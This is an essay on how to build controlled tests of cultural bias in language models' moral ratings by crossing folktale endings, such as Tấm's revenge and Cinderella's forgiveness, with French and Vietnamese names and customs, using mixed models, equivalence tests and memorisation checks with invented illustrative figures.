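An invented vignette is better than an edited folktale for measuring how a Korean name affects a rating, because it takes less work and is easier to control. Edited folktales are worth the extra work if the tester wants to know how models judge the stories that people actually tell, in which an act such as Tấm's revenge follows a long history of provocation.

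## How to build a controlled test from folktale variants

Each recorded variant ties certain events to certain names, customs and turns of phrase. To control the comparison, a tester has to recombine these elements in every combination, so that the Vietnamese heroine's revenge also appears with French names and the French heroine's forgiveness with Vietnamese ones.

### From variants to event lists

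The first step is to choose tale types in which a character deliberately does something that reasonable people could disagree about, such as stealing from a rich giant or breaking a promise to a monster. The murders in The Robber Bridegroom don't qualify because reasonable people would agree that they are wrong.

The tester then lists the events in each variant, recording who does what to whom, what they know at the time, and what happens as a result. Names, food, clothes and places go on a separate list of cultural markers. A folklorist compares both lists with the recorded text, and readers from each culture look for events that would mean something different in their culture, such as an engaged woman's visit to her suitor's house.

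Some details belong on both lists. The names Tấm and Cám, for example, hint at which girl is better, so the tester has to find French names that do the same or remove the hint from both versions.

Researchers who study reading in a foreign language already make swaps like these. Erten and Razı (2009), in *The effects of cultural familiarity on reading comprehension*, moved Irwin Shaw's story "The Girls in Their Summer Dresses" from New York to the Turkish city of Çanakkale. Michael and Frances became Coşkun and Özlem, and their steak became a fish, but the order of the actions stayed the same. They also replaced a football game with a women's basketball championship, which could change the moral situation because the story is about a wife who is hurt that her husband keeps looking at other women.

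The 44 Turkish students in the experiment understood the Turkish version better than the original. A folktale test therefore needs a few questions about what happened in each version, because a low rating could otherwise come from a misunderstanding.

### Crossing events with markers

The ratings in this example are invented. Four short Cinderella stories begin with the same account of a stepsister's cruelty. Two end with the heroine forgiving her stepsister, and two with the heroine tricking her into jumping into boiling water. Each ending appears once with French markers and once with Vietnamese ones. A model rates how justifiable the heroine's treatment of her stepsister is, from 1 (never justifiable) to 7 (always justifiable).

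| | French markers | Vietnamese markers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgiving ending | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Revenge ending | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The original tales pair French markers with forgiveness and Vietnamese markers with revenge. A tester who had only those two would see ratings of 6.2 and 3.4, a gap of 2.8 points. The other two stories show that nearly all of this gap is due to the events. Changing the ending moves the rating by 2.6 points with either set of markers, and changing the markers moves it by 0.2 with either ending.

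Now suppose the model gives the Vietnamese revenge story 4.4 instead of 3.4. It now rates the same revenge 0.8 points higher when the avenger is Vietnamese, which is a double standard. Someone who saw only the original tales would miss this and would probably think the model had become fairer, because the gap between those tales falls to 1.8.

### Origin labels, placebos and ratings

Each of the four stories also needs a version that begins by stating its origin, for example "This is a story from Vietnam". That makes eight texts per tale type. Comparing them shows whether a model reacts to the markers alone or only when the prompt names the country. Placebo changes, such as replacing one set of French names with another, give a baseline.

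Including acts that cultures shouldn't disagree about also helps. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares moral ratings in nine languages for 15 short stories in which a society's institutions should matter and nine stories in which they shouldn't. The ratings varied across languages just as much for the second group. Without that group, readers could have mistaken the variation for an effect of institutions. In a Cinderella story, the control act might be a servant returning a lost purse.

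For each text, the tester asks the model to rate the act, the character and the tale's stance separately, in new conversations and with several wordings of each question. All versions should be in one language, and the model should reason in that language.

People in France and Vietnam then rate careful translations of the same texts, so that the readers match the cultures in the stories, as they did in Wu and Piper's study. Readers in both countries should see both sets of markers, but each person should read only one version of a tale so that nobody can spot what changed. The spread of their ratings matters as well as the average, because people in *Whose Norms?* (2026) agreed with each other least when they judged scenarios from their own country.

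### The statistical model

With many tale types, the tester can't compare every cell by eye. A mixed model estimates all the effects at once:

rating = b₀ + b₁E + b₂M + b₃L + b₄EM + b₅EL + b₆ML + b₇EML + tale + (tale × M) + paraphrase + error

E is +½ for the ending that human readers judge more favourably and −½ for the other. M is +½ for French markers and −½ for Vietnamese ones. L is +½ if the text states its origin and −½ if it doesn't. With this coding, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are differences in rating points. The last column uses the second version of the example, in which the Vietnamese revenge story is rated 4.4.

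| Term | What it measures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b₀ | The average rating of all versions | 5.05 |
| b₁E | How much higher the milder ending scores | 2.1 |
| b₂M | How much higher the same events score with French markers | −0.3 |
| b₃L | The effect of stating an origin | – |
| b₄EM | How much the French advantage differs between the two endings | 1.0 |
| b₅EL | Whether stating an origin matters more for one ending | – |
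| b₆ML | Whether stating the origin strengthens the effect of the markers | – |
| b₇EML | Whether stating the origin changes b₄ | – |
| tale | How far ratings of this tale type are from the average | – |
| tale × M | How far the effect of the markers in this tale type is from the average | – |
| paraphrase | The effect of one particular way of writing the story | – |
| error | What remains, including differences between repeated answers | – |

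The value of b₂ alone would be misleading here, because −0.3 is the average of a French advantage of 0.2 for forgiveness and a Vietnamese advantage of 0.8 for revenge. The interaction b₄ shows how much these two effects differ, which is 0.2 − (−0.8) = 1.0.

The tale and paraphrase terms are random effects, which means the statistical model treats the chosen tales and wordings as a sample from a larger set and estimates how much members of that set vary. *New Report*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, draws the same distinction for AI benchmarks. A score can describe a system's performance on the questions it answered or on the wider population of similar questions, and the second estimate is less certain. The claim that a language model "judges Vietnamese heroines more leniently" is about the wider population of tales.

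Fitting the statistical model takes more than one answer per text, because with only one, a real interaction can't be told apart from random variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs for this reason. The statistical model also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 on the rating scale means as much as the step from 5 to 6. If many ratings are at the ends of the scale, the tester should check the results with a model for ordered categories, as Kishore (2026) recommends in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*.

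### Why more tales are better than more answers

Repeated answers about one Cinderella are cheap, but they add little precision.

Suppose the gap between French and Vietnamese versions of the same events has a standard deviation of 0.6 from one tale type to another, 0.4 between paraphrases of one tale, and 0.8 between repeated answers. With T tale types, P paraphrases of each and R repeated answers, the uncertainty in the average gap is:

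standard error = √[ 0.6² / T + 0.4² / (T × P) + 0.8² / (T × P × R) ]

| Tale types | Paraphrases of each | Repeated answers | Total pairs of answers | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 50 | 500 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 2 | 5 | 500 | 0.10 |

The two designs use the same number of answers, but the one with 50 tale types is three times as precise. With five tale types, even an unlimited number of repeats would leave the standard error at about 0.30, because R appears only in the last part of the formula. The formula assumes that the tales are independent, so it overstates the precision gained from closely related ones.

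Kishore's simulated data on the scoring of language learners' writing show the same thing. Asking one model the same question five times instead of once raised the reliability of the scores only from 0.74 to 0.78. Four answers spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used real data and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been, because they ignored variation from sources such as prompt wording and model choice.

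In psychology, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* similarly argues that researchers who repeat an experiment should sample new materials as carefully as new people, and that they often need more materials than the original study had.

### Showing that nothing shifted

A model may treat the two cultures differently even if the markers have no statistically significant effect, because the test may have been too small to detect the difference.

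Henriques (2013), in *Foreignness and Familiarity*, ran into this problem with human readers. Her 56 students read two translated Latin American stories, one with foreign names and words and one with familiar replacements (such as Arthur for Artur). They noticed the foreignness but rated the characters much the same, and she concluded that it had no impact on their evaluations. On a seven-point scale of agreement that Artur or Arthur was considerate, the averages were 4.1 and 4.0, each with a standard error of 0.25. But the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, a wide range for this scale.

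An equivalence test can support a claim of no meaningful shift. The tester chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.3 points. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference of +0.3 or more and a difference of −0.3 or less. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3.

Suppose the markers have an estimated effect of 0.05. With 50 tale types and a standard error of 0.10, the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21, so the tester can say that any average shift is smaller than 0.3. With five tale types and a standard error of 0.30, the interval runs from −0.44 to 0.54, which is too wide to establish either a shift or the absence of one.

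A standard formula gives the number of tale types needed for an 80% chance of passing the test if the true shift is zero:

number of tale types = [ (1.645 + 1.282) × s / m ]²

Here m is the margin of 0.3, and s is how much the measured gap varies between tale types. With two paraphrases and five repeated answers, s is about 0.71 in this example, so the tester needs 48 tale types. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses 0.842 in the formula instead of 1.282, which lowers the requirement to 35. But when the true difference is zero, each of the two one-sided tests has a real chance of failing, so the chance of passing both with 35 tale types is closer to 60%. If the true difference is 0.1, the tester needs about 78.

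The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could widen it until the data pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from the data and acknowledges that they only exclude effects above a certain size and don't establish equivalence. For a folktale test, the tester could use the human ratings to set the margin, for example by picking a difference small enough that French and Vietnamese readers wouldn't consider it unfair.

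An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects, as it partly did in the example, so each ending needs its own equivalence test.

The tester should also check that the model responds to the story's content, since a model that gave every text a 5 would pass. Priest (2026) made this check in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, a study of consumer complaints. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social class, with instructions to keep the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided what the customer should get. Style had only small effects, but changing a relevant fact had effects 49 to 387 times as large, which showed that the systems weren't ignoring the text. In the folktale test, comparing the model's ratings of forgiveness and revenge provides the same check.

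### Checking for memory

A model may base its answer on a famous version of the tale instead of the text in the prompt, which is especially likely to matter when the tester has swapped the ending. The simplest precaution is to use unfamiliar variants, such as a villager's telling from an archive. The tester can then check how familiar the model is with each one.

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether nine models had memorised a set of riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one to complete. All nine finished "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost word for word, but there were other riddles that no model could finish. The test therefore identifies problem texts as well as the models that memorise the most. For folktales, it would work best on texts with a fixed wording, such as the Grimms'.

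*OWL* (2025) tests models' memory of books in several languages by hiding a character's name, which is hard to guess from context alone. Names in folktales may be easier to guess. *ANIMASK* reports false alarms from names that any model could guess, and "Cinderella" is an obvious guess for a girl who sleeps among the ashes.

A disguised retelling keeps the events but changes the names, setting and wording. To check whether the disguise works, the tester can give a model the first half and ask for an ending. If the model finishes a disguised Tấm and Cám with boiling water and a barrel of salted flesh, it has almost certainly drawn on the original. Adeeba and colleagues classify generated stories that follow a known plot with different characters as "disguised memorisation".

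The tester can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, which tale a story resembles. But a model may identify the tale without relying on it, and Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows how to separate the two. In Asch's conformity experiment, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. Bose put models in this situation and varied both whether the prompt named the experiment and whether it used lines or invented strings of symbols.

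| gpt-oss-120B's rate of following the group | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original task with lines | 0% | 83% |
| New task with symbols | 0% | 39% |

The model seems to have conformed because the prompt mentioned Asch rather than because of group pressure. Bose warns that the name may have worked as an instruction, so the result doesn't prove that the model was recalling the experiment.

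The same design suits folktales. A tester could present Tấm's revenge in its original and disguised forms, with and without the title. If the extra 0.8 points for the Vietnamese avenger appear only when the prompt names the tale, they probably come from what people have written about Tấm, not from Vietnamese names in general.

### What rewriting costs

The crossed design requires stories that nobody ever told, such as a French heroine who salts her stepsister's flesh. If a language model rewrites the stories, it may also remove the teller's voice. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) finds that models make personal stories more formal. In one person's account of a painful break-up, GPT-5.4 changed "We'd been friends since year 9" to "We had been friends since Year 9".

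Rewriting can also introduce bias. In Priest's study, the styles had a consistent effect across both rewriting models, but it accounted for only an estimated 1.6% of the variation in one system's decisions between versions of the same complaint. Most of the rest came from differences between the two rewriting models, the wording of individual rewrites, the order of the options and random noise. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of them for factual changes that could affect the decision. A tester who used one model for all the French versions and another for all the Vietnamese ones could easily mistake a difference between the models for a cultural one.

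Models may have particular trouble with revenge. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examines stories by GPT-4o mini and finds that serious conflict stays in the background and the hero usually solves problems by organising the community. A model that tends to play down conflict might soften Tấm's revenge while adding French markers. The French heroine would then get a higher rating because her act was milder.

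Adding cultural details is no safer. In *TALES* (Bhagat, Dave and colleagues, 2025), 108 people from 71 regions of India checked stories about Indian cultures written by six models and found that 88% misrepresented the culture in some way. Models may also blur traditions together. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) had Claude and Gemini produce stories from three very different Indian traditions and found the stories fairly similar to one another, though the study was small, with only 54 stories.

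The safest method is to have people replace the markers by hand from a fixed list and leave every other word alone. A simple program can then blank out the listed words and confirm that the French and Vietnamese versions are otherwise identical. Where a swap requires a larger change, editors from both cultures should check it without knowing what the test is about. This keeps the rewriting from changing what the characters do, though it won't make the stories authentic.

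### Reading the results

Four patterns have fairly clear explanations:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Ratings depend strongly on the ending, and equivalence tests rule out a meaningful effect of the markers for either ending | Plot sensitivity: the model is judging what the characters do |
| The same events get different ratings with different markers, and the gap remains when both texts state the same customs | A double standard |
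| The gap disappears when both texts state the same customs, and it had the same direction as the gap between French and Vietnamese readers | Cultural knowledge: the model was filling in local norms, more or less correctly |
| Gaps are no larger than those from placebo changes, and their direction changes with the paraphrase or the question | Noise |

In the invented example, the tester could add a sentence to both revenge stories saying that the villagers thought a wronged daughter was entitled to revenge. If the ratings change from 3.6 and 4.4 to 4.5 and 4.5, the original gap probably came from an assumption that revenge was more acceptable in Vietnam. If they change to 4.2 and 5.0, the added sentence has raised both ratings without removing the double standard.

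Cultural knowledge is the hardest of the four explanations to establish. A model may have assumed a custom that doesn't exist. The gap will then disappear when the text states the real custom, but human readers won't show a similar gap. A match with human readers on a few tales could also be luck, since Eriksson and colleagues found that models identify differences between societies only weakly, so the tester should check whether the model's gaps follow the human ones across many tales.

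A bias that differs between tales can also be hard to tell from noise. A model might favour the French heroine in Cinderella and the Vietnamese hero in a tale about theft, so that the average effect of the markers is zero. Testing new paraphrases can help distinguish the two. If the French heroine keeps her advantage in five new paraphrases of Cinderella, the markers are probably affecting the model's judgment of that tale.
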